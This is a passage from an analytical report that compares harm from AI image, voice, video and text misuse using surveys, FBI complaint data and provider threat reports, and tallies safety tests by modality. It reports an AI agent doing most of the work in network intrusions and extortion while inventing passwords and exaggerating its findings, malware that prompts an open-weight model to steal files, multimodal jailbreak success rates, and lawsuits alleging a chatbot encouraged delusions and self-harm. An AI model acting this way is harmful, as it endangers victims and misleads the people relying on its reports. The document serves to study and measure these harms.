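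The IWF also receives reports directly from victims through Report Remove, a service it runs with the charity Childline, where people under 18 in the UK can report sexual images of themselves. In the first half of 2026, the service received 420 reports in which the child believed that at least some of the images were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves say* (2026). Analysts confirmed that 268 of the 420 involved illegal material, compared with 221 of the 397. "Fake" includes ordinary photo editing, and the form has offered the "fake" option only since 2025, so the 2025 total may cover less than a full year. Still, children can tell more reliably than a scanner or an analyst whether a picture is of them and whether they posed for it.

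### What surveys add

The CyberTipline and the IWF don't cover adults, and they miss children who tell nobody. Surveys can reach both groups, and three are especially useful here.

In *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery*, Umbach, Henry and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 adults in ten countries, including the United States, South Korea and Mexico, about what they called deepfake pornography. They found that 2.2% said they had been victims of it and 1.8% said they had targeted others with it. For *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025), Thorn, an American nonprofit that supplies companies with tools for detecting CSAM, asked 1,200 people aged 13 to 20 in the United States about "deepfake nudes". One in 17 said someone had made such images of them. UNICEF, the child-protection network ECPAT and INTERPOL asked children in 11 countries whether anyone had turned their pictures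 into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In results published in 2026, they estimated that this had happened to at least 1.2 million children, and to one child in 25 in some of the countries.

A survey's sampling margin shows how far its result might be off simply because researchers questioned some people and not others. For a random sample of n people in which a share p say yes, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n). Applied to the three surveys, it gives:

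| Survey | Who answered | Share saying yes | Sampling margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umbach and colleagues | 16,000 adults, ten countries | 2.2% | ±0.2 points |
| Thorn | 1,200 people aged 13 to 20, US | 5.9% | ±1.3 points |
| UNICEF, ECPAT and INTERPOL | Children, 11 countries | About 4% in some countries | ±1.2 points for a sample of 1,000 in one country |

Young people may well be two or three times as likely as adults to become victims, but the table can't establish this because the surveys differ in too many other ways. They took place in different countries and in different years, while the tools were rapidly getting easier to use. The UNICEF question covers a single year. The wording differs too, and a teenager who has heard of nudify apps may understand "deepfake nudes" better than a 60-year-old understands "deepfake pornography". Umbach and colleagues describe public awareness of the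 problem as nascent.

Surveys also can't divide this harm between images and video, or by how the model was released. A fake nude can be a picture or a video, and victims seldom know what kind of model produced it. Survey results can still show how much harm comes from images and video together.

### From a share to a number of victims

Multiplying a survey share by the adult population gives an estimated number of victims. In a country of 100 million adults (an invented figure), 2.2% would be 2.2 million victims. The sampling margin of 0.2 points moves that estimate by about 200,000 in either direction, but this range reflects only sampling error.

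The larger danger is wrong answers. Some people who were never victims will say yes because they clicked carelessly, misunderstood the term, or believed a blackmailer who was bluffing about having a fake video. Suppose that just 1% of non-victims do this. Because nearly everyone is a non-victim, they add almost a million false victims to the estimate. Errors also run the other way, since some victims don't know about the images and others would rather not say. With f for the share of non-victims who wrongly say yes and d for the share of victims who say yes:

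true share = (observed share − f) ÷ (d − f)

For an observed share of 2.2%, this gives:

| Non-victims who say yes (f) | Victims who say yes (d) | True share | Victims among 100 million adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 2.2% | 2.2 million |
| 1% | 100% | 1.2% | 1.2 million |
| 2% | 100% | 0.2% | 200,000 |
| 1% | 50% | 2.4% | 2.4 million |

If 2% of answers are false rather than none, the implied number of victims falls by nine-tenths, and the sampling margin doesn't account for this. A bigger sample wouldn't help, because it would contain the same proportion of mistaken answers. In the last row, the two kinds of error happen to cancel out, but nobody could tell that from the survey alone.

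False positive answers distort survey estimates more when the event is rarer. Correcting for a 1% rate of such answers removes 45% of the reported victims when the observed share is 2.2%, about a quarter when it is 4%, and about a sixth when it is 5.9%, as in Thorn's survey. Amazon's scan is an extreme case of the same problem. The company checked billions of files, so an error rate of about 0.1% or less was enough to produce over a million false matches, which far outnumbered the 4,376 real ones.

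Amazon could send its matches to human reviewers. Survey researchers can similarly ask everyone who says yes what happened, when, and how they found out, then remove answers that describe something else. They can also ask about something that almost nobody has experienced, to estimate how many people say yes regardless of what is asked. Without such checks, a survey in which 2% say yes is weak evidence for any particular number of victims.

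Thorn's survey can still be good evidence that official counts are far too low. The United States has roughly 35 million people aged 13 to 20, so the share who told Thorn they were victims implies about two million victims. Some are 18 or older and fall outside NCMEC's work, and many images may not meet the legal definition of CSAM. But even if nine out of ten yes answers were wrong, about 200,000 victims would remain, several hundred times the roughly 275 NCMEC could identify.

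Companies must by law report CSAM, and analysts label it, but the reporting law doesn't cover phishing emails. This widens the gap in detection between images and text, so comparisons between modalities will exaggerate sexual images' share of the harm, even though the counts of these images are too low.

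## Measuring fraud, hacking and deception with voice, video and text models

Most counts of AI-assisted fraud start with reports from victims, who know how much money they lost but often don't know whether the scammer used AI. American victims can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, whose figures for 2025 were the first to cover AI, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

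### What the FBI counted

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* gives 22,364 AI-related complaints, with losses of $893 million. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.877 billion, so the AI-related shares were:

- complaints: 22,364 ÷ 1,008,597 = 2.2%
- losses: $0.893 billion ÷ $20.877 billion = 4.3%

The average loss was about $40,000 in AI-related complaints and $21,000 in all complaints. Investment scams, which tend to cause large losses, made up 19% of the AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints. Without them, the averages are much closer, at about $14,500 and $13,100, so the overall gap doesn't mean that AI makes a given scam twice as costly.

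Investment scams also account for $632 million of the AI-related losses, or 71%. The table shows how often complaints of the main types mentioned AI:

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of all complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of all losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
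| Romance and false relationships | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Tech support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 803 | 0.4% | $10.3 million | 4.8% |

In business email compromise, a scammer poses as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments. The FBI lists a crime type for only 13,496 of the AI-related complaints. Its table of all crimes also leaves out about 240,000 complaints, so many complaints probably have no assigned type.

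The FBI labels a complaint "AI Related" whenever it mentions AI. This can overcount AI use, since a victim who bought shares in a nonexistent "AI trading robot" will mention AI even if the scammer never used any. It can also miss cases where the victim doesn't suspect AI. Phishing has the lowest share of complaints that mention AI, although a chatbot can write a convincing phishing email in seconds.

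Age may also affect whether people mention AI. It came up in 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 or older and 2.7% of those from people under 18. Younger victims may encounter more AI, or they may be quicker to suspect it.

The label also combines all the modalities. The FBI describes investment scammers who use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and others who use fake videos and voices of celebrities. The $632 million includes both, and the report doesn't break it down. Romance scams can involve chatbot scripts, generated profile pictures and cloned voices. The only figure mainly about voice is for "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble. Victims reported losing over $5 million to these, less than 1% of the AI-related total. Even that figure may include calls by human impostors, since scammers were posing as grandchildren long before voice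 cloning.

Losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, while losses to those with a reported AI link came to $632 million. The FBI argues from this gap that many victims don't realize how far AI is involved. That is plausible, but the gap doesn't establish it, because the remaining losses include both scams with undetected AI and scams with no AI, and the complaints can't be used to separate the two.

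### How many victims never complain

Surveys can include people who never contacted the FBI. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) surveyed 5,173 American adults from a panel recruited by probability sampling. Six percent had personally lost money to a scam in 2025. The results imply about 15 million victims nationwide and losses of roughly $68 billion. Victims had reported only 13% of the scams to the Federal Trade Commission or federal law enforcement.

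Gallup also asked what each scam had involved, and 12% of the answers included "AI or a deepfake". That is more than five times the FBI's 2.2%, but the two figures are compatible because Gallup asked everyone directly about AI, while the FBI's label depends on a complainant mentioning it. Multiplying 6% by 12% suggests that about 0.7% of adults, or 1.8 million people, lost money in 2025 to a scam they thought involved AI, which is about 80 times the number of AI-related complaints.

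The 1.8 million is a rough figure. The 12% comes from only about 500 scams, so its sampling margin is about three points either way. Some of those scams happened to another member of the respondent's household, and respondents were guessing about the scammer's tools. But even if three-quarters of those guesses were wrong, the FBI would still have received only about one complaint for every 20 victims.

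The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, also tried to correct for missing reports. It estimates that AI-enabled fraud cost $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group's estimates for AI-enabled fraud and for all online crime are both about seven times the FBI's, so AI's share of the losses stays at about 4%. Multiplying everything by the same number corrects for victims who don't complain, but not for those who complain without noticing AI.

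### Surveys about cloned voices

Independent figures for voice cloning alone are harder to find. Gallup combined AI and deepfakes in one question. AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026), a poll of 1,133 adults by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, covers impersonation of a friend or relative by any method. Among people who had seen scam attempts, 21% of those aged 60 or older reported this kind of impersonation, compared with 6% of those under 30. Many of these attempts may have been text messages or posts from a stolen account, so the share who heard a cloned voice is probably lower.

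Companies that sell protection against scams have published much higher figures. In *AI Scams Are Breaking the Way America Talks* (2026), from the caller-ID app maker Truecaller, 29.7% of 1,614 American adults said they had received a deepfake voice call. The antivirus company Malwarebytes surveyed 1,500 adults in the United States and four European countries, and half had encountered an AI-driven scam in the past year, according to Help Net Security's *9 out of 10 people can no longer distinguish real from AI-generated* (2026). McAfee, another antivirus company, found that one person in four had experienced a voice-cloning scam or knew someone who had, according to Entrepreneur's *Your Next Scam Call Could Sound Exactly Like Your Child*.

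| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Losing money to any scam in 2025 | 6% |
| Gallup | AI or a deepfake, among scams that succeeded | 12% |
| AP-NORC | Impersonation of a friend or relative, by any method | 6% of those under 30, 21% of those 60 or older |
| Truecaller | A deepfake voice call from a supposed relative, celebrity or public figure | 30% |
| Malwarebytes, in Help Net Security | Encountering any AI-driven scam in the past year | 50% |
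| McAfee, in Entrepreneur | Experiencing a voice-cloning scam or knowing someone who had | 25% |

Much of the difference comes from the survey questions. Gallup counted people who had lost money, while Truecaller and Malwarebytes counted people who had encountered a scam. Truecaller also included fake celebrities and public figures, so a recorded call in a politician's voice would qualify. Malwarebytes included manipulated product reviews and personalized messages, so its figure isn't mainly about voice.

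Another problem with McAfee's question is that several people can report the same victim. In the AP-NORC poll, 17% of adults had given money to a scammer at some point, but 51% knew someone who had. Suppose 3% of people have experienced a voice-cloning scam and each person would know if any of nine friends or relatives had. The chance that a respondent or at least one of the nine has experienced one is then 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. McAfee's "one in four" could therefore reflect a personal rate of about 3%.

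Truecaller's sample may also be unrepresentative. Its survey was online, as Porter notes in *Truecaller Report*, and people who choose to answer online questions about phone fraud may have had more trouble with it than others. One sign of this is that 24.8% of respondents said they had lost money to scam calls or texts, about four times the share that Gallup found for scams of every kind. The surveys cover slightly different periods and define scams differently, but this seems unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

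The companies' figures are also hard to reconcile. According to Entrepreneur's headline, 77% of people who received a voice-cloning scam call lost money. If 30% of adults had received such a call, as Truecaller found, about 23% would have lost money to voice-cloning scams alone. That is far more than the 6% who told Gallup they had lost money to any scam in 2025.

Finally, people can't reliably tell whether they have encountered AI. In the Malwarebytes survey, 85% of respondents said they could no longer tell real content from AI-generated content, yet half said they had encountered an AI-driven scam. They may have answered both questions honestly, but people who can't recognize AI-generated content may also be wrong about whether a scam used AI. The companies also benefit commercially from alarming numbers, though they could have arrived at these honestly.

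### Whether listeners can recognize a clone

Listening experiments show how far to trust people's reports of cloned voices. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) cloned the voices of 220 people with ElevenLabs' commercial service. They played pairs of recordings to 304 listeners and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't mention AI, which made this more like a real scam call. When one recording was a clone of the other speaker, the typical listener said they were the same person about 80% of the time, compared with 11% for two similar-sounding real people.

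Barrington and colleagues then told another 300 listeners that some of the voices were artificial and asked them to identify which ones. They identified 61% of the clones and 67% of the real voices, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Listeners did slightly better with longer recordings.

Listeners did worse in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), judging 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The researchers had removed breaths and other noises from all the recordings, which may have made the real voices sound less natural. Judgments of the real voices also depended partly on what else listeners heard. In a separate test, different listeners heard the same real recordings alongside generic AI voices instead of clones, and judged 81% of the real recordings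 to be human.

*A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports that an earlier experiment found accuracy of about 73% in both English and Mandarin. The largest study, *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people playing an online game. Players recognized 71% of the fakes, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but correctly identified only 64% of the real recordings, down from 73%. The average for fakes includes recordings made with some old and clumsy systems. Players recognized only 61% of the fakes made with commercial systems, which are easy for scammers to obtain.

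The game's players were volunteers and tended to be young, so the exact percentages may not apply to the general public. The increase in false alarms still matters for surveys. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 calls that seem to come from family use a cloned voice, and people judge them as the players did. They would correctly suspect 7 of the clones and wrongly suspect about 355 of the 990 real callers, so only 2% of their suspicions would be right. People are much less suspicious on ordinary calls than in a game where half the recordings are fake, so the true false-alarm rate must be far lower. But as with the surveys on sexual deepfakes, even a low rate can produce most of the reports.

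Training seems to help only a little. Müller and Choong found that accuracy rose from 67% in players' first five rounds to 71% after 15, though the players who continued may have been better to begin with. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed listeners' brain activity without making them better at telling real voices from deepfakes.

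None of these tests closely reproduces a call from a frightened relative. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer by using the openings of scam calls, with pauses and filler words. Its 22 listeners were right only 37.5% of the time, worse than guessing. But the study used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those particular voices. The AI voices also didn't imitate anyone in particular.

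Most listeners in the larger experiments had never met the speakers, whereas a parent knows their child's voice well. That familiarity could help a parent notice mistakes in a cloned voice, but fear or a familiar number on the screen could make them less careful. *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) simulated scam calls with the cloned voices of participants' own relatives and friends, from numbers the participants trusted. The calls were highly persuasive, but only 14 people took part, too few to estimate how often such calls would work on the public.

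There is good evidence that scammers can clone a voice convincingly with a cheap commercial service, but much less evidence about how often they do. A scammer can also pose as a bank employee without cloning anyone's voice, and then it hardly matters whether the voice is human or artificial.

### What the providers' threat reports add

Victims see little of how scammers and hackers use text models, but the companies that host the models can read the requests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports on accounts they have caught misusing their models. The reports cover text in a broad sense, including code and the commands an AI agent issues while breaking into a network.

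In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI reported disrupting more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam operations, hacking groups and covert influence campaigns. It found that most were using AI to speed up familiar methods, such as translating scam messages and writing replies, rather than to do something new. OpenAI also estimated that people used ChatGPT up to three times as often to identify scams as to carry them out. But that estimate doesn't measure money lost or saved, and a single successful scam can cost more than many warnings save.

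Influence campaigns show especially clearly how output differs from harm. Operators used ChatGPT to write posts and comments in several languages, but OpenAI found that many of the campaigns in its reports attracted few real readers. The number of posts reflects the operators' effort and doesn't measure how many people they persuaded.

Google reached a similar conclusion about hacking in *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025). Government-backed groups from more than 20 countries had used its Gemini model for research, translation and fixing code. Gemini had made them more productive but hadn't given them new capabilities.

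Later in 2025 Anthropic found cases in which AI did much more of the work. Its August 2025 threat report describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming assistant, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. The AI helped break into networks, choose which data to steal and set the ransom demands. The large cyberattack that Anthropic disclosed in November was a spying campaign against about 30 organizations, which the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The AI did an estimated 80% to 90% of the work. However, only a few of the attacks succeeded, and the model sometimes invented passwords or exaggerated what it had found.

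The FBI's data would probably miss most of this. It includes only 16 AI-related ransomware complaints, with reported losses of $0. The $0 figure greatly understates the harm because the FBI doesn't normally count lost business or repair costs as ransomware losses, and some companies report no amount. Anthropic could connect the attacks on the 17 organizations to AI because it had the attacker's conversations, while the victims had only the traces the attacker left on their networks.

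The threat reports can't provide a total either. Companies count networks, accounts or cases, and one network might be three people running a small scam or a large state operation. Companies choose which cases to publish and seldom estimate victims or losses. A company that investigates more will find more, so a rising number of cases may reflect better detection.

They also see mainly their own services, so they miss most misuse of open-weight models, though investigators sometimes find evidence of it in other ways. In November 2025, Google described malware called PROMPTSTEAL, which Russian hackers had used against Ukraine. It used Qwen, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to write commands for stealing files. Google could tell because the malware contained its instructions to Qwen and sent them through Hugging Face. Malware writers leave less evidence when they run the model themselves.

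The finding that AI mostly speeds up existing methods is dated because it rests largely on models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models are considerably better at programming. Even if the finding still holds, the harm could be large. A scammer who can write to ten times as many people with the same effort could find substantially more victims, even though each message is ordinary.

### Chatbots that harm their own users

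The most publicized harm from text models in 2026 was mostly not misuse. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Tech Policy Press, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI has defended its protections for young users, and the courts have yet to rule on the allegations.

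This comparison excludes harm to a chatbot's own users, though that harm can be as serious as anything in the fraud data. The complaints also allege that ChatGPT assisted violence. If a user sought help to attack someone and then carried out the attack, the comparison would include that case.

The lawsuits give companies a strong reason to protect chat in particular. In a chatbot case, the family may have the whole conversation, showing which company provided the chatbot. The victim of a phishing email usually can't sue because they can't identify the company whose model wrote it. A company could therefore put a lot of effort into text safety without aiming much of it at fraud or hacking. If researchers count all of that effort but only the harm from misuse, text will look better protected against misuse than it is.

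### How voice, video and text compare

Reported losses are heavily concentrated in investment fraud, and the surveys contain no evidence to the contrary. Reported losses from family emergency scams with cloned voices are around $5 million a year in the United States. Multiplying this by seven, as the Consumer Federation of America did for all online crime, would give about $35 million, still far less than the uncorrected $632 million in AI-related investment losses. We can be moderately confident about this difference. But cloned voices also appear in investment and business fraud, so the total for voice could be many times higher.

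Video and text are much harder to rank. Suppose fake video accounted for the entire $632 million. Victims reported another $8.0 billion in investment scam losses without mentioning AI. If scammers used AI-written messages in the scams behind just 8% of that amount, the losses involving text would equal those attributed to video. The FBI describes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion, as long deceptions conducted largely through messaging platforms. Scammers could plausibly have used chatbots for 8% of that work.

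This counts money lost in scams that used AI, including money they would have taken without it. Organized groups in Southeast Asia run many of the cryptocurrency scams with forced labor, so they already have people to write messages. If they used AI to take half of the $8.0 billion, and it raised those takings by 10%, the additional loss would be about $360 million, less than the $632 million. But video needs the same correction, since scammers used false celebrity endorsements before they could fake a video. No source measures the additional loss for either modality.

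Gallup found that 70% of scams that included a phone call also included text messages, and half of all scams used at least two methods of communication. A victim might see a fake video, spend weeks exchanging messages with a supposed adviser and then speak to a cloned voice. Attributing the whole loss to the video because it was the most noticeable part would repeat the bias of the incident databases, where deepfakes make up most of the AI fraud recorded.

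AI-written text is therefore probably involved in more fraud than cloned voices or fake video, because almost every long scam needs messages and victims rarely recognize who wrote them. This ranking warrants moderate confidence at best, and there isn't enough evidence to say which modality causes the largest additional loss. Text models are clearly the main kind involved in hacking, since the work consists of code and commands, but no published total allows a comparison with fraud in dollars.

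## Measuring how much safety work each modality gets

Safety work is harder to measure than harm, because most of it happens inside companies, while harm leaves victims and complaints. No major developer publishes its safety budget or staffing by modality. A company might struggle to work out this split even internally, because the same reviewer may ban one account for phishing and another for fake nudes.

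Researchers can measure safety work in four ways, each of which misses a different part of it. They can count published safety tests, count research papers, measure the space each modality gets in system cards (documents in which developers describe how they tested a model), and count the risks named in safety frameworks (policies on which dangers would make a developer hold a model back).

### Safety tests up to 2023

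The best starting point is a review by Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who found more than 200 tests that appeared between January 2018 and December 15, 2023 and had been applied to a generative AI system. The count includes red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and studies of how people use a system. To find the tests, they searched Google Scholar, Web of Science and the websites of AI policy organizations for the names of risks and well-known models. They also read system cards, followed citations and invited submissions through an online form.

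For each test, the researchers recorded the method, the type of risk, how much real-world context it covered, and the modality. They coded the test's modality separately from the model's, because someone can run a text-only test on a model that also makes images. When a test didn't clearly belong to one modality, they classified it by the output it evaluated.

The vast majority tested only text. Four tested audio and none tested video. Their public repository has 250 rows, and sorting these by the output that each test evaluates gives the following counts:

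| Output evaluated | All types of risk | Malicious use only |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 173 (69%) | 11 |
| Image | 33 (13%) | 3 |
| Audio | 1 (under 1%) | 0 |
| Video | 0 | 0 |
| A label, such as "toxic" or "fake" | 19 (8%) | 0 |
| Other or none | 24 (10%) | 0 |

A few works take up two or three rows, so the shares are approximate. Ten of the 19 label tests apply the label to text, and counting them as text would raise text's share to 73%. That is close to the 75% in an earlier version of the review, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), whose data collection ended two months earlier.

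The repository has four entries for audio models. Only one evaluates audio that a model produced, by checking whether a music generator repeats recordings from its training data. Two concern programs that detect fake recordings, and the fourth estimates how much energy audio models use. None tests whether a system will clone someone's voice without permission, which is the main way people misuse voice models.

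The malicious use column is the most relevant here, but it contains only 14 rows, under 6% of the total, while 101 rows concern stereotypes, unequal treatment and toxic language. So although text received most of the testing, most of that testing was not about misuse. Fourteen rows are also too few to reliably estimate how effort is split between text and images. Some tests relevant to misuse are also filed under other categories. For example, testers of OpenAI's image model DALL-E 3 tried to make pictures of public figures and fake official documents, and the repository lists this under misinformation.

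### How far to trust the count

Rauh and colleagues' search probably missed some image and voice tests. Their search terms included the model names GPT, Llama, Claude and DALL-E, but not Stable Diffusion, Midjourney or ElevenLabs, although their other search methods found some tests of Stable Diffusion. They also searched only for publications in English.

Even so, text's lead is too large for these omissions to explain. Text would make up only half of the repository if the search had missed 96 tests of other modalities, nearly three times the number of image tests it found.

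The zero for video partly reflects the search's scope and timing. Rauh and colleagues excluded tests that nobody had applied to a generative system, which removed some research on harmful video. Convincing video generators also barely existed at the time. OpenAI first showed its video model Sora in February 2024, two months after the search ended.

Counting tests also treats a list of 100 questions as equal to a study that took a year. It leaves out tests that companies don't publish and other kinds of safety work, such as building filters and investigating abusive accounts.

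Most of the tests also measure only what the model produces. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) reports that 85.6% of the tests in the earlier version of the review measured a system's capabilities, 9.1% studied people interacting with it, and 5.3% looked at wider effects on society. A capability test shows whether a chatbot will write a phishing email, but finding out whether anyone falls for it takes a study with people, like the Reuters investigation with elderly volunteers.

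### Why text came first

Rauh and colleagues think the concentration on text is probably due to "widespread access and immediacy of text-related risks" and not to a principled assessment of where harm is likely to occur. Text systems spread rapidly, which may have led to more research on their risks.

They have some support for the second half of that claim. Systems that could produce convincing speech and music already existed, so a lack of capable models doesn't explain the lack of audio tests. They also point out that audio models probably work better for some dialects than others, since some voices are overrepresented in training data. Researchers had documented the same problem in speech recognition, but nobody had a test for it in generative systems.

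The first half is an informed guess. The review didn't cover researchers' reasons for choosing text, or compare products with similar risks but different numbers of users. It also contains evidence for another explanation, that text tests are easy to reuse. The paper on OpenAI's GPT-3 used a modified version of a 2019 test for biased sentiment. DeepMind then expanded the test's list of prompts for its Gopher model, and Google drew on that list for PaLM 2. Teams testing a new text model could start with existing tests, while teams testing a voice model had almost none.

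As a shortcut for other modalities, Rauh and colleagues suggest turning the output into text and running a text test on it. A program can transcribe speech or caption a picture. But a transcript doesn't include tone of voice, and it can't show that the voice belongs to a real person who never agreed to its use. A researcher could therefore add dozens of "audio" tests to the count without testing for voice cloning.

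### What a model accepts and what it produces

Researchers have published many more tests for images, sound and video since 2023, but many of these test the inputs a model accepts, while misuse harm usually depends on what the model produces. If someone asks aloud for instructions to make a weapon and the model writes them out, the harmful output still counts as text.

*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tests how models respond to harmful requests in different input formats. It uses 24 versions of each of 972 requests, for a total of 23,328 tests. One version is plain text, while others put the harmful phrase in a picture, a recording or a video, or in sound and vision at once. A language model judges the replies.

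A model that can't understand a noisy recording may give a harmless reply by accident, which would make it look safer than it is. Pan and colleagues therefore measured harmful replies only among the requests that the model had understood:

conditional attack success rate = harmful replies to understood requests ÷ all understood requests

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a rate of 4% when a request used a single modality and 26% when it combined sound, vision and text. For MiniCPM-o 2.6, a small open-weight model, the rate rose from 16% to 59%. Both models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. This suggests that safety training works less well when the same request is presented in a more complicated form. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model will make a harmful picture or recording, so it belongs under text in a count by output.

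In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested the outputs of systems that generate video with sound. They wrote 11,024 harmful requests, using every combination of two or more kinds of input. Experts judged whether each result showed the harmful scene the request described. Seedance 2, a hosted service, produced such a scene for 34% of the requests. Three open-weight generators did so for 73% to 92% of the requests tested on them.

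Their paper also lists 11 earlier benchmarks for image and video generators. Seven cover video, all from 2024 or later, so the gap that Rauh and colleagues found for video has narrowed considerably. Five cover images, including one that also covers video, and none cover sound. The list is only a selection, but it suggests that generated speech has received the least attention.

The new benchmark also isn't designed around the most common kinds of misuse. Its five categories are violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate and politically sensitive content, and none is specifically for impersonation or sexual images of a real person. A video generator could refuse to generate any nudity and still show a politician saying something they never said. Testing of image models is also limited because testers in most countries can't legally try to produce CSAM.

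### The mix of modalities in one test suite

Jiang and colleagues also built a guard model, a program that checks requests and replies for harmful content. They tested it on 32 existing tasks, which show what safety researchers now have available for each modality:

| Material to check | Tasks | Items to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 14 (44%) | 17,904 (29%) |
| Audio, with or without text | 7 (22%) | 8,845 (14%) |
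| Image | 3 (9%) | 3,607 (6%) |
| Video | 3 (9%) | 1,369 (2%) |
| Text with an image | 3 (9%) | 25,031 (41%) |
| Text with a video | 2 (6%) | 4,661 (8%) |

Text has the largest share of tasks, at 44%, but 29% of items. Text with an image has the most items because one dataset supplies 21,000 of them. The result depends on the unit counted, as it does with abuse reports and abuse files.

Text's shares of 69% in 2023 and 44% now are not comparable, because Rauh and colleagues tried to collect every test, while this suite is a selection for a guard that handles all modalities. Most of its tasks involve checking what a user sends in, and only eight involve checking a model's reply. Five of these use text, two use audio and one uses answers to questions about pictures, so none of the eight involves a picture or video that a model generated. The three video-only datasets date from 2018 to 2020,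 before AI could make convincing video.

Two other counts from the same paper more directly reflect the work of building safeguards. Text alone makes up 59% of the 87,211 examples used to train the guard, compared with 12% for video, 8% for audio and 7% for images. The rest combine text with another modality. Of the eight models that Jiang and colleagues compared with the guard, two process only text, three process text and images, one handles video, and only two can process sound.

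### Some tests take far more work than others

Testing video takes more human effort than testing text. Pan and colleagues could leave the judging to a language model, whose judgments closely matched people's. Jiang and colleagues used three AI models to judge generated videos, but all three agreed on only 62% of them. By majority vote, the models labeled 49% of the videos harmful. They missed harm that came from picture and sound together, and they sometimes missed text or symbols on screen.

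Three human experts judged all 32,592 videos, giving nearly 98,000 verdicts. All three agreed on 96% of the videos, and they labeled 76% harmful. One such benchmark may take more work than several text benchmarks, so counting tests probably understates the effort spent on video. The labeling work also gives researchers with small budgets a reason to choose text, regardless of where they think the harm is.

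Even a large number of text tests may not cover the product people use, because researchers usually send their questions through a programming interface, while most people use a chat page. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared these two surfaces for ChatGPT. They call the surfaces "modalities", which could confuse anyone collecting studies by keyword. They sent 401 questions about bias and safety to the same model through both, with and without web search, and repeated each question three times.

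Without web search, the chat page was slightly less accurate than the programming interface. Turning on search lowered accuracy by up to eight percentage points, and in some conditions the model gave inconsistent answers to 21% of the questions. Testing a model through one interface is therefore imperfect evidence of how it behaves through the other, even for text. The questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show that either interface is easier to misuse.

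### Research papers

Counting papers captures some work that doesn't produce a reusable test, such as new training methods and studies of how people misuse a system. A researcher chooses institutions and a date range, collects the papers those institutions published in that period, and sorts them by topic and modality. Papers often have authors from several institutions, so each institution should get credit only for its share of authors. If two of a paper's four authors work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper.

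*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities, dated January 2020 to March 2025. With the help of a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of the papers, or 12%, as research on safety and reliability. They then searched titles and abstracts for words linked to high-risk uses of AI, such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, they found such words in 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities'.

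These small percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers, not of safety research, and many of the papers that matched weren't about safety. They also don't measure how much research looks at AI in actual use. To estimate that, Strauss and colleagues had two AI models sort the papers on testing and evaluation, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantially with systems already in use.

Their search most relevant to misuse, for "misinformation", "disinformation", "spam" and "phishing", found the equivalent of 8 company papers out of 1,527 and 53 university papers out of 3,578, or about 1% overall. Only four papers in the whole collection dealt with moderation and filtering. Those are among the main protections on hosted services, so companies may be doing a lot of this work without publishing it.

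The collection can't show how research divides among modalities. Strauss and colleagues found most of the papers by searching for terms such as "language model", "GPT" and "transformer", and they describe their sample as emphasizing text. Their search could easily miss papers on cloned voices or image generators that use none of those terms. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests. Measuring the division among modalities would require a new search with terms such as "diffusion model", "text-to-image", "speech synthesis" and "voice cloning".

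Paper counts may also be getting worse as a measure of company effort. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the institutions published less AI research in 2024 than in 2023, with an especially steep drop at Google DeepMind. They suggest the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons and concentrating more on its products. If so, a company could increase its safety work while publishing fewer papers.

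### System cards

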